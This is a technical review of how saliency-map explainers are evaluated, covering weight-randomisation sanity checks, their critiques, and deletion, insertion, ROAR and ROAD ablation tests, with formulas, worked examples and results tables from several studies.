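Guided Backpropagation's map now depended on the network. For the espresso and baboon photographs, the map was positive only on the espresso when the network was trained, but on both photographs when the network was random. The plain gradient did the same. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the weight test gives no reason to prefer either method, and that it may be too weak to distinguish explanation methods at all.

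Yona and Greenfeld show example maps but give no similarity scores, and an effect on one specially designed task is enough to make the average non-zero. A non-zero average therefore doesn't establish whether the map depends on training for chest X-rays, which is what a radiologist needs to know. The result also doesn't overturn the finding by Nie and colleagues that Guided Backpropagation barely distinguishes between classes on ordinary photographs. Both can hold if a network trained on pairs of photographs learns to discard information about the irrelevant one, because Zheng and colleagues found that such maps show the information a network keeps. But Yona and Greenfeld do establish that a failure on single-object images is ambiguous, and that a tester can resolve the ambiguity by adding a second object that the network must ignore.

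### Text and images

The results for images also do not carry over directly to text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues scrambled the weights of an Inception network, which classifies photographs, and of BERT, a transformer they had trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They tested Integrated Gradients with and without multiplying by the input's distance from the baseline.

For photographs, the version with multiplication kept the outlines, while the version without it looked random from the third scrambled layer onward and had an SSIM about half as high. For text, both versions changed immediately, and their median cosine similarity to the original was close to zero. A word's attribution is the sum of hundreds of signed numbers with no visible pattern, so the multiplication leaves no outline.

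Part of this contrast comes from the measures, because Kokhlikyan and colleagues used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. When they computed the signed rank correlation for both, the median was near zero for text, and the correlation for photographs also fell to about zero after the first layer was scrambled. Images still differ from text because an image map from a scrambled model can look like the image and mislead the reader, while a list of word scores has no such resemblance.

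### Why noise does well and a faithful map may do badly

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised a more serious objection in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, based on two tests that ranked the methods differently. Guided Backpropagation and several forms of LRP did worse on the weight test than the plain gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. The researchers then used each map to choose 30 patches of an image, replaced these with blurred copies, and recorded how far the network's output fell. On this occlusion test, Guided Backpropagation and LRP clearly beat the three gradient methods. The experiment covered three networks and 1,000 photographs.

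One cause of the contradiction is the way the weight test measures similarity. For matching patches of two maps A and B,

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where μ stands for a patch's mean, σ² for its variance and σ_AB for the covariance, which is positive when the two patches rise and fall together. C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If B is noise unrelated to A, the covariance is zero. The first factor is at most 1 in size, so

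SSIM ≤ C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

The bound is 0.0009 / 0.0209, or about 0.04, when the variances are 0.01 and C₂ is 0.0009, the usual value for maps that range from 0 to 1. Low similarity counts as success in this test, so noise gets a nearly perfect score. Binder and colleagues proved that, for fixed means and variances, no map does better on average unless its covariance is negative. They showed that rank correlation and mean squared error have the same flaw.

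Noise can also hide a failure. Suppose an explainer produces exactly the same map before and after the weights are scrambled, with a variance of 0.01. The covariance is also 0.01, and SSIM is 1, the worst possible result. If independent noise with a variance of 0.03 is added to each map, the covariance stays at 0.01 but both variances rise to 0.04, so SSIM falls to 0.0209 / 0.0809, or 0.26. The explainer now seems far more sensitive to the weights, although the map under the noise has not changed. The work on shattered gradients found that plain gradients of deep networks contain a lot of this kind of noise.

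The other cause is that the scrambling starts from the top. Binder and colleagues write the network as g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers, which keep their training, and g is the scrambled layers above them. If φ does not respond to a pixel, the output cannot respond to it either, whatever g is. A faithful map should therefore give that pixel a score near zero both before and after scrambling. When the researchers scrambled VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, LRP maps still left out the surface of a lake and areas of grass.

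Skip connections preserve even more, because they carry signals around the scrambled weights. When the researchers scrambled one layer near the top of a 34-layer residual network, the logits of the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with their original values, and the LRP map barely changed. They then split the map into two parts. The part that had passed through the skip connection was nearly identical to before, and only the weaker part from the scrambled weights was different. Because the network still behaved much as before, a completely new map would have been wrong.

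Strong activations also tend to survive. Suppose that one group of n_L inputs to a unit is at least K times as strong as another group of n_S inputs, and that the unit's new weights are random. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group matches or exceeds it is at most

½ − (1/π) × arctan(K / √(n_S / n_L))

For groups of equal size and K = 10, this is about 3%, and with four times as many weak inputs it is only 6%. Regions that strongly activate the lower layers will therefore usually dominate the map regardless of the upper weights. The theorem covers a single unit, and the researchers rely on example maps to extend it to whole networks. It also covers only the size of contributions. Random weights can easily reverse their signs, which is another reason to compare signed maps.

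These arguments explain why a good map may change only partly, but the occlusion result does not prove that Guided Backpropagation is faithful. Blurring the main object will lower the score of almost any competent classifier, so a method that merely outlines objects could also do well on the occlusion test. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion has its own faults, since it produces unnatural images. They accept that changing the model should change the explanation. They conclude that the weight test can show whether scrambling affects the map, but that the size of the effect should not be used to choose between two explainers that both pass.

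### Averaging the noise away or measuring complexity

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. Instead of scrambling from the top, one scrambles from the layer nearest the input upward, and the other scrambles everything at once.

The order of scrambling affects how much the saliency maps change. On ImageNet, accuracy fell to chance, about 0.1%, after the researchers scrambled just one layer, whether they started at the top or the bottom. But starting at the top leaves the trained lower layers to process the image, while starting at the bottom feeds noise-like signals to every layer above. The maps lost their similarity to the originals faster when scrambling started at the bottom, and the Guided Backpropagation maps, which had seemed almost unaffected by the weights, changed much more.

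Their smoothed test averages each explainer's maps over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing the trained and scrambled networks:

similarity( average of M(xᵢ, trained), average of M(xᵢ, scrambled) )

Averaging removes much of the noise that made gradient methods look sensitive. Their SSIM rose strongly, while Guided Backpropagation's hardly changed. The largest gap in SSIM between any two explainers shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on an 18-layer residual network. This supports the objection by Binder and colleagues, but most of the gap remains. Averaging also changes what is tested, since a plain gradient averaged over noisy inputs is SmoothGrad, and someone who intends to use the original noisy map needs to know about its noise.

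The other repair does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the attributions of each map into 100 bins and computes the entropy, which is low if most values fall into a few bins and high if they spread evenly:

entropy = −Σ p_b log p_b

complexity score = (entropy after scrambling − entropy before) / entropy before

Here p_b is the share of attributions in bin b. For example, a map with four bins and shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.94. If scrambling spreads the values evenly across the bins, the entropy rises to 1.39 and the score is 0.47. The idea is that a random network has nothing definite to explain, so its map should be more disordered.

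Hedström and colleagues applied this to ten explainers on four combinations of network and dataset. Guided Backpropagation now ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original result, and no explainer was consistently best. As a control, they also tested random numbers in place of a map. These ranked lower than in the original test, as they should, but in some settings they still did slightly better than Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a form of LRP.

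The complexity score ignores where the values in a map are because it uses only their histogram. If scrambling moved every highlight on an X-ray from the lungs to a corner without changing the values, the score would be zero. An explainer that highlighted the same pixels before and after scrambling could still score well if its values became more spread out.

The researchers also rated the reliability of the tests themselves from 0 to 1, by checking whether small disturbances left the results unchanged and large ones changed them. Across 16 combinations of setting and explainer group, the complexity test scored highest nine times, the smoothed test seven times and the original never. But many of the differences were small, and no test scored above 0.74. Every explainer's output changed to some extent when the weights did, so all of them passed by the yes-or-no standard.

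### Making the classes compete for pixels

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, changed the saliency method rather than the test. They noticed that gradient × input maps of a handwritten 3 clearly show the 3 whichever class the map is for. Many pixels receive positive scores for several classes at once, and these are the pixels that remain visible after scrambling.

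Their remedy computes a gradient × input map for every class. In the chosen class's map, a positive score stays only if it is the pixel's highest across all classes, and a negative score stays only if it is the lowest. All other scores become zero. For example, if a pixel scores 0.5 for "3" and 0.8 for "5", it disappears from the map for "3" because it supports "5" more.

In a random network with k classes, each class is equally likely to give a pixel its highest score, so the chosen class does so with probability 1/k. With the rule for negative scores included, such a network with 1,000 classes should keep only about 2 scores in 1,000. A trained network keeps far more because the scores for a class add up at least roughly to its logit, and the predicted class often has a logit two to four times as high as the others, which gives it the highest score at many pixels.

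Gupta and Arora judged the maps by eye and found that they behaved as predicted. On VGG-19, the map of a bird went almost blank when they scrambled any single layer, while ordinary gradient × input still showed the bird. Competition also removed much of the bird from LRP maps of a scrambled VGG-16. In the label test, the digit was no longer visible in the map from a network that had memorised more than 98% of its shuffled labels.

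Passing in this way says little about whether the remaining pixels are the right ones. Consider an explainer that runs an edge detector and shares out each class's logit in proportion to the strength of the edges:

score of pixel i for class c = S_c × Eᵢ / Σⱼ Eⱼ

Here Eᵢ is the edge strength at pixel i. The scores sum to the logit, as completeness requires when the baseline's logit is zero. In the trained network, the predicted class has the highest logit, so if that logit is positive, the class also has the highest score at every edge pixel and the map shows an outline. After the weights are scrambled, the same class will rarely have the highest or lowest of 1,000 logits, so the map is nearly always blank. This explainer therefore passes the weight test even though the network has no influence on where its highlights fall.

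### Running the test and reading the result

*GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026) tested Integrated Gradients and gradient × input on a weather-forecasting network that predicts the state of the atmosphere. It randomised all the weights at once, using five different seeds, and compared maps from the trained network with maps from the randomised networks, the randomised networks' maps with each other, and each kind of map with the input. It used ordinary correlation because most attributions were close to zero, which would have inflated rank correlation, as black pixels did for MNIST.

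Comparing maps from two random networks is the most useful control because it shows how much similarity comes from the image, the architecture and the explainer without any training. For Integrated Gradients, maps from a trained and a random network were less alike than maps from two random networks, and the maps had almost no spatial correlation with the input. The results held for 50 randomly chosen forecasts and for the 50 with the largest errors, and gradient × input did about equally well. Both methods therefore passed on weather data even though they had kept the outline of a bird in an image test, so testers need to run the check on their own task.

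Without such controls, the numbers are hard to interpret. *FedXCrop* (2026) randomised the weights of a network that recognises crop diseases. With only the classifier layer randomised, the rank correlation with the original map was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. With the whole network randomised, it was 0.18 and 0.26. The paper treats this as a partial failure of SmoothGrad, whose maps it attributes largely to low-level image structure. That may be right, but Binder and colleagues would also expect a high value like 0.75 while the lower layers keep their training. Comparing maps from two random networks would show whether 0.26 is more than the image alone produces.

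Changing either the similarity measure or the order in which layers are scrambled can reverse the test's result. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original after full randomisation, which alone would suggest clear failure, but its rank correlation was negative and the top 10% of patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) scrambled the last three layers of VGG-16 and found a rank correlation of about 1.00 for a variant of LRP, while SSIM was only 0.45 to 0.56. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.02 at one layer when scrambling from the top, but 0.92 when scrambling only that layer.

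Some newer studies have adapted their measures. *Playing the network backward* (2026) replaces SSIM with rank correlation because of the criticism by Binder and colleagues, but rank correlation also rewards noise. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) scrambles ten randomly chosen layers and measures change as one minus the absolute correlation, so a map whose signs have all flipped counts as unchanged.

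A sensible procedure is to randomise the whole network with several seeds, keep the map's signs if the claim depends on them, and leave out pixels that must be zero. At least two measures should agree, and the report should include the comparison between random networks. If retraining is feasible, the label test adds a check that weight scrambling cannot, because it uses a fully trained network that differs only in having learned the wrong labels.

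A map fails the test if it resembles the maps of random networks as closely as those maps resemble one another, and if that similarity is well above the level for noise. A map that fails is not evidence of what this network has learned, so it can't be used to find a fault in the network, reveal a shortcut in the training data or show that one network is better than another. The highlighted region may still matter to the prediction, since an outline of the lungs can include the tissue that the network uses, but the map is not evidence that it does. If the image contains only one object, the tester should repeat the test with a second, irrelevant object before concluding that the map fails.

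A pass shows only that the map depends on training. Sarpong and Commey call the two tests necessary but not sufficient, because an explainer can pass both and still be uninformative. A lower similarity also doesn't make one explainer better than another. Suppose explainer A's maps from the trained network correlate at 0.1 with its maps from the scrambled network, while explainer B's correlate at 0.3. Before preferring A, the tester should add slight noise to the image and recompute both maps with the trained network. If A's two maps then correlate at only 0.15 while B's correlate at 0.9, nearly all of A's apparent sensitivity to the weights is noise, and B has changed far more in response to the scrambling.

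## Testing by removing what the map highlights

A randomisation test can show that a map depends on what the network learned, but not that the highlighted parts matter to the output. A tester can check whether they matter with an ablation test, which removes the parts that the map ranks highest and measures how far the score falls.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, described earlier, each compare the original input with one altered version. *RISE* (2018), which introduced the explainer of that name, instead tracks the class's probability as the image is altered in many steps. In the deletion test, the tester removes parts of the image, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the probability after each step. In the insertion test, the tester starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the parts in the same order. Each test's score is the area under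 the resulting probability curve. A good map has a small deletion area, because the probability falls early, and a large insertion area, because it rises early.

Take an image divided into four patches. Removing them in the order of the map's ranking gives confidences of 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Each step covers a quarter of the image, so the area is

¼ × [(0.9 + 0.4)/2 + (0.4 + 0.2)/2 + (0.2 + 0.1)/2 + (0.1 + 0.1)/2] = 0.30

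Removing the patches in the reverse order gives confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, with an area of 0.70. Read backwards, these values form the insertion curve. For example, only the top-ranked patch is visible after three removals in reverse order or after the first insertion step, and the confidence is 0.6 in both cases. If both tests fill the gaps in the same way, a map's insertion area always equals the deletion area of the reversed ranking.

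A deletion area of 0.30 is only informative when compared with the average for random orders. If random orders average 0.50 on this image, the map highlights patches that matter to the network. If they average 0.32, the network loses confidence whichever patches the tester removes, and the map's ranking is almost no better than a random one. Every test needs a random ranking as a control because the random level can't be guessed in advance. It was 0.21 in one of the studies below and 0.51 in another. The reverse of a random order is also a random order, so random rankings have equal deletion and insertion areas on average when both tests use the same filling. The insertion area minus the deletion area therefore averages zero for random rankings. For the four patches, this difference is 0.40.

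Early in a deletion test the image is still close to the original, while early in an insertion test it is almost blank. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) notes that the first steps largely determine both scores and therefore treats deletion as more relevant. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) also treats deletion as more relevant, and adds that sharper maps tend to do better on deletion and more spread-out maps on insertion.

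The difference can reverse a ranking, so reporting only one of the two curves partly determines which explainer comes out best. In the benchmark by Kowsar and colleagues, Grad-CAM had the best insertion area of 11 explainers for ResNet-50 on photographs, 0.630, and the worst deletion area, 0.165. Guided IG, a variant of Integrated Gradients, had the best deletion area, 0.038, but an insertion area of only 0.279.

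### Lost evidence or a strange input

A photograph with hundreds of grey holes is unlike anything in the training data. The network's confidence may fall because evidence was removed or because the image is unfamiliar, and the curve doesn't distinguish between these causes.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the second effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. Only about 13 of the 76 points the first network lost came from losing information that a new network could not recover.

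The random control can't fully account for this strangeness, because it differs from map to map. A map that scatters its top scores over single pixels produces many small holes with sharp borders, while a smooth map produces one large hole. The network may react quite differently to the two, regardless of what evidence was removed.

### What to put in the gap

A tester can try to make the altered image look less strange by choosing a different replacement for the removed pixels. Black is the easiest choice and often the worst, because it adds edges and may itself be evidence, as on a chest X-ray. Blurring avoids hard edges but keeps colour and rough shape, so the network may still recognise the object. Infilling estimates the missing pixels from those around them. The result looks more natural, but it can restore the evidence, for example by filling a gap in a zebra's flank with more stripes.

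With transformers, the tester can block all attention to a patch instead of altering its pixels. This avoids giving the network artificial pixels, but the network still makes its prediction from fewer patches than usual.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much the choice of replacement for removed patches matters for breast MRI. They used 1,022 scans of single breasts, labelled as no lesion, benign or malignant, and kept 116 for testing. Their classifier was a transformer that reads a three-dimensional scan as a series of slices. They removed patches in steps of 5% and averaged the deletion areas over the three classes. Two of the four replacements were black and white, with intensities of −10 and 10 on the rescaled scans, both outside the range of the test data. The third was the lowest intensity in each scan, and the fourth was attention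 masking.

| Ranking | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Lower areas are better. Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR combine gradients with attention values, and HiResCAM multiplies gradients and feature maps cell by cell instead of averaging the gradients first. A second version of GMAR had the same areas. (Elsewhere the paper gives GMAR 0.445 under attention masking, so one of the two figures must be a slip.)

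With black patches, none of the maps could be distinguished from a random ranking. They scored between 0.346 and 0.358, and random rankings scored 0.355. A network that gave every scan the same answer would average 0.333, because its three probabilities sum to 1. Random rankings scored so close to this that a few black patches anywhere in the scan were probably enough to make the output useless. With attention masking, Grad-CAM was clearly better than chance, scoring 0.336 against 0.512 for random rankings.

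Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout led under every replacement except black, where no method had a meaningful lead. Grad-CAM had the larger insertion area (0.637 against 0.621), while Gradient Attention Rollout did better over the first 30% of deletions (0.110 against 0.117). The uncertainty ranges overlap in both cases, so the study doesn't show which of the two is better.

Comparisons of this kind can be unfair because a deletion curve follows the probability of one class, while some maps are the same for every class. A map of the attention in the last layer, for instance, shows where the network collects information, whichever diagnosis the user asks about. For a fairer comparison, Poolpol and colleagues also made class-agnostic versions of the gradient methods by averaging their maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients.

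| Map, under attention masking | For one class | Class-agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| Last-layer attention | – | 0.407 |
| Attention Rollout | – | 0.413 |

Grad-CAM lost most of its advantage over a random ranking and fell behind plain attention. Much of its lead therefore came from being given the class to explain. That is useful if the claim is about the evidence for "malignant", but it is no reason to think Grad-CAM locates the network's evidence better in general.

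The study covers one network and one dataset, and the network was right on only 57% of the test scans. Poolpol and colleagues reply that faithfulness concerns the network as it is, regardless of its accuracy. That is correct as a definition, but the results in the table may still differ for a better network, particularly one that tolerates black patches.

### Retraining after each removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed another way to deal with strange inputs, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which trains a network on them. The tester computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. A better map should lead to lower accuracy.

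They applied ROAR to ResNet-50 on ImageNet, on photographs of food (Food 101) and on photographs of birds (Birdsnap). They removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels and trained five networks for each setting. Besides random rankings, they used an edge filter as a control. These are the accuracies, in per cent, with 90% of the pixels removed:

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
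| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Edge filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Plain gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

The three basic methods and ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than random on all three datasets. With SmoothGrad on Food 101, the new networks still reached 83.14% accuracy after the 90% of pixels it ranked highest were removed. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy maps. The table shows results for both applied to the plain gradient.

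The basic methods did worse than random partly because their rankings used signed values, so a pixel with a strongly negative gradient counted as unimportant and stayed in the image. When Hooker and colleagues squared the values first, these methods did slightly better than random. A ROAR result therefore depends on both the map and how its signs are handled.

One objection to ROAR is that the retrained network is different from the one the map explains. Hooker and colleagues answer that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not fall, they say that either the original network did not use those pixels or other pixels carried the same information. They expect to detect the second case by removing more and more pixels, since accuracy should drop sharply once all the pixels carrying that information are gone. Until then,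 a perfectly faithful map can score poorly because the retrained network uses redundant pixels that the original network did not.

Hooker and colleagues' own test on artificial data shows how different the answers to the two questions can be. Each example had 16 numbers. Four of them carried information about the label, and all 16 contained noise from a common source. The researchers removed the 12 uninformative numbers first, following the worst possible ranking. A linear model without retraining lost accuracy quickly, while retrained models lost none until 75% of the numbers were gone and the informative ones began to be removed. They count this as a success for retraining.

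But the original model may have had a use for the uninformative numbers. Suppose that the label depends on z, that n is noise, and that the inputs are

x₁ = z + n,  x₂ = z − n,  x₃ = n

A model that computes x₁ − x₃ recovers z exactly. On its own, x₃ carries no information about the label, but removing it leaves this model with z + n. A retrained model can compute (x₁ + x₂)/2 instead and lose no accuracy. For the claim that the original model relies on x₃, the test without retraining therefore gives the right answer and ROAR gives the wrong one. ROAR measures which inputs hold information that a new network cannot find elsewhere, so its results depend on the data as much as on the model. It also rates an explainer over a whole dataset and cannot check a single map. The next section covers DiffROAR, a variant that compares top-ranked with bottom-ranked pixels.

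### Information in the shape of the hole

Retraining creates its own problem, because the new network can learn from the holes left by the removed pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example in which a network classifies whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map highlights the object, so the tester removes it. But the hole is in the same place as the object was, so the retrained network can use it to classify every image correctly. Accuracy stays at 100%, and ROAR gives the good map the worst possible score.

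They split the effect into parts using mutual information, I, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. With C for the class, M for the mask of removed pixels and x′ for the altered image,

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side determines the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is what the remaining pixels reveal once the mask is known, which is what the tester wants to measure. The second is what the mask reveals by itself. The last is what the mask would add for someone who already has the altered image, and it is zero if the holes are plainly visible. In the left-or-right task the three terms are 0, 1 and 0, so the altered image still reveals the full bit. If the filling hid the holes perfectly, the terms would be 0, 1 and 1, and the altered image would reveal none of that bit.

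The leak is large in practice. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the black-and-white masks alone. With one explainer's masks, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

Their repair, remove-and-debias (ROAD), fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise:

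x(i, j) = ⅙ × (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + ¹⁄₁₂ × (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)

If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, they contribute 0.4 and 0.1 respectively, so the missing pixel is set to 0.5. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, the software solves the equations for all of them together. The added noise stops a network from recognising filled pixels by their exact fit to their neighbours.

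Rong and colleagues ranked eight explainers in several ways and correlated the rankings:

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Noisy infilling |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-first and lowest-first removal, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Highest-first and lowest-first removal, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, highest first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, lowest first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

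When removed pixels were replaced with a fixed colour, the ranking of explainers depended on the order of removal. With infilling, the rankings from different orders mostly agreed, and retraining made so little difference that ROAD omits it. For one explainer, this cut the computing time from 3,903 seconds to 33. Omitting retraining also means that ROAD tests the original network, which avoids the main objection to ROAR.

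Among four versions of Integrated Gradients, the one with ordinary SmoothGrad came last when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first and replaced with a fixed colour before retraining, much as Hooker and colleagues had found. It came first when the removed pixels were infilled instead. Some of SmoothGrad's poor showing under ROAR in the previous table may therefore have come from informative masks rather than bad maps.

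ROAD doesn't remove every effect of shape. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred finished maps and reran ROAR and ROAD. Blurring a map uses no information about the network, the image or the label, so it cannot add any. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where smoothing one explainer's maps brought its ROAR result level with Grad-CAM's.

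Blurring might simply make a map better. If a map is the true importance of each pixel plus independent noise, averaging neighbouring values brings the ranking closer to the truth, even though the blurred map holds less information. Song and colleagues' result doesn't rule this out, but their random controls show that the shape of the removed area affects accuracy even when there is no map to improve. On CUB-200, another set of bird photographs, retrained networks reached 70.99% accuracy after a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28.15% after one random rectangle of the same area was removed. With 90% of the pixels removed, the accuracies were 61.95% and 5.33%, respectively.

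Removing an uninformative rectangle thus does about as much damage as removing the pixels highlighted by the best methods did on Birdsnap. Hooker and colleagues observed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects, while other methods remove scattered pixels. Their only random control also removed scattered pixels. Infilling probably has the same bias, since it can restore a single missing pixel from its neighbours but not the middle of a large hole. A random control is fair only if its holes have roughly the same shape as those left by the map.

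### Whether the measures agree

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, treated the measures like psychological tests and asked how consistent they are. They used a convolutional network with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and all 10,000 test images. They compared the size of the plain gradient, gradient × input, SHAP, a relative of LRP called deep Taylor decomposition, and an edge detector. One measure was the average drop over the first L pixels removed,

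AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) × Σₖ [S(x) − S(x with k pixels removed)]

where S is here the predicted class's probability. They removed either the highest-ranked pixels first, where a large drop is good, or the lowest-ranked, where a small drop is good. Another measure, faithfulness, correlated each pixel's attribution with the drop from removing that pixel alone.

The best-performing method depended on what replaced the removed pixels. When the highest-ranked pixels were removed first, gradient × input did best with the average colour as the replacement, and SHAP did best with random colours. Removing the lowest-ranked pixels first reversed the order, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition doing best and gradient × input doing worst. An edge detector gives low scores to areas of uniform colour, where replacing a few pixels has little effect on the network's confidence. The lowest-ranked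 pixels in gradient × input and SHAP have negative scores, so removing them should raise the confidence. Both methods did poorly because the network was already almost certain about most images. On 1,600 images where it was less confident, both did better than removing pixels in a random order.

To see whether a measure ranks the explainers in the same order on every image, Tomsett and colleagues computed Krippendorff's alpha:

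α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means that the explainers rank the same on every image, and 0 means that their rankings agree no more than chance. Values below 0.65 usually count as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector, which was easy to rank. An explainer that scores best on average may therefore score worse than others on the image a user cares about.

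The measures also disagreed with each other. Across images, faithfulness correlated with the highest-first drop at only 0.00 to 0.34. The highest-first and lowest-first drops correlated at 0.11 to 0.77, depending on the explainer. These positive correlations mean that the two tests tend to disagree, because a large drop is good in one and bad in the other. The likely cause is that the model loses confidence on some images whatever the tester removes. Comparing each map with random orders on the same image would remove much of this effect.

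Tomsett and colleagues tested one small network and present their numbers as an illustration. The work on ROAD suggests that some of the inconsistency came from filling removed pixels with a fixed colour, but even in that work, results averaged over many images correlated at only about 0.6 between the two removal orders.

### A sharper map that did worse

Even an imperfect test can correct a visual impression. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, built a small network that recognises 38 hand signs with 96.37% accuracy. They explained it with Grad-CAM and with Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights each position of a feature map separately. The Grad-CAM++ maps were compact and stayed on the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and some of its surroundings. Since many signs differ in the position of a single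 finger, most people would probably prefer the sharper maps. The researchers tested both on 200 images:

| Measure | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area | 0.081 | 0.110 | 0.211 |
| Insertion area | 0.888 | 0.774 | 0.605 |
| Average drop | 53.71% | 97.40% | – |
| Images with increased confidence | 7.50% | 0.50% | – |

Both maps beat the random ranking, and the broader map scored better on every measure. Ahmed and Syfullah conclude that the network uses evidence from the whole hand, so a map restricted to the fingers leaves out part of that evidence. The deletion result is the more convincing one, because that test tends to favour sharp maps. The random ranking used scattered pixels, though, so the margin over random is less certain than the difference between the two smooth maps. The two curves also probably used different fillings, since with the same filling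 the random scores should have been about equal, not 0.211 and 0.605.

The last two rows are much weaker evidence. To compute them, the tester multiplies the image by the map, scaled from 0 to 1, so that only the highlighted parts remain visible. With p for the original probability and p′ for the probability after masking,

average drop = average of max(0, p − p′) / p

The other score counts the images for which p′ is higher than p. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) leaves out both scores because Zhang and colleagues found a flaw in them in 2024 and proposed a corrected alternative. By definition, average drop is better for maps that cover more of the image, and Grad-CAM's maps covered more than those of Grad-CAM++. A map that gives the maximum value to every pixel but one explains nothing, but it leaves the image almost unchanged, so its average drop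 is close to zero, the best possible value. Deletion and insertion avoid this problem because they remove or add the same number of pixels for each map being compared.

### Choosing a protocol and reporting it

To test a claim about one particular network, the tester should leave that network unchanged. Attention masking is the best available replacement for transformers, and ROAD's noisy infilling is a reasonable default for convolutional networks. The test is worth repeating with another replacement, such as blur. If the map beats the random control with only one of them, the test has not shown that the highlighted parts matter. ROAR is better for finding which pixels of a dataset carry information about the label. The ROAR test then also needs a network trained on the masks alone, to measure how well the masks predict the label.

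The random control should remove regions similar in shape to those removed using the map. One option is to use the same explainer's map of a different image, which has the right smoothness and also shows how much of the result comes from objects usually being near the centre. An edge filter is a useful extra control. These curves can fail for models that combine images and text, which a later section covers.

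A report of the test should state what replaced the removed patches, how large the patches were, how negative scores were treated, and whether the curve follows a logit or a probability. It should show the deletion and insertion curves next to the random ones, with the spread across images as well as the average. Song and colleagues also recommend reporting how smooth the maps are. In their data, smoothness alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between explainers.

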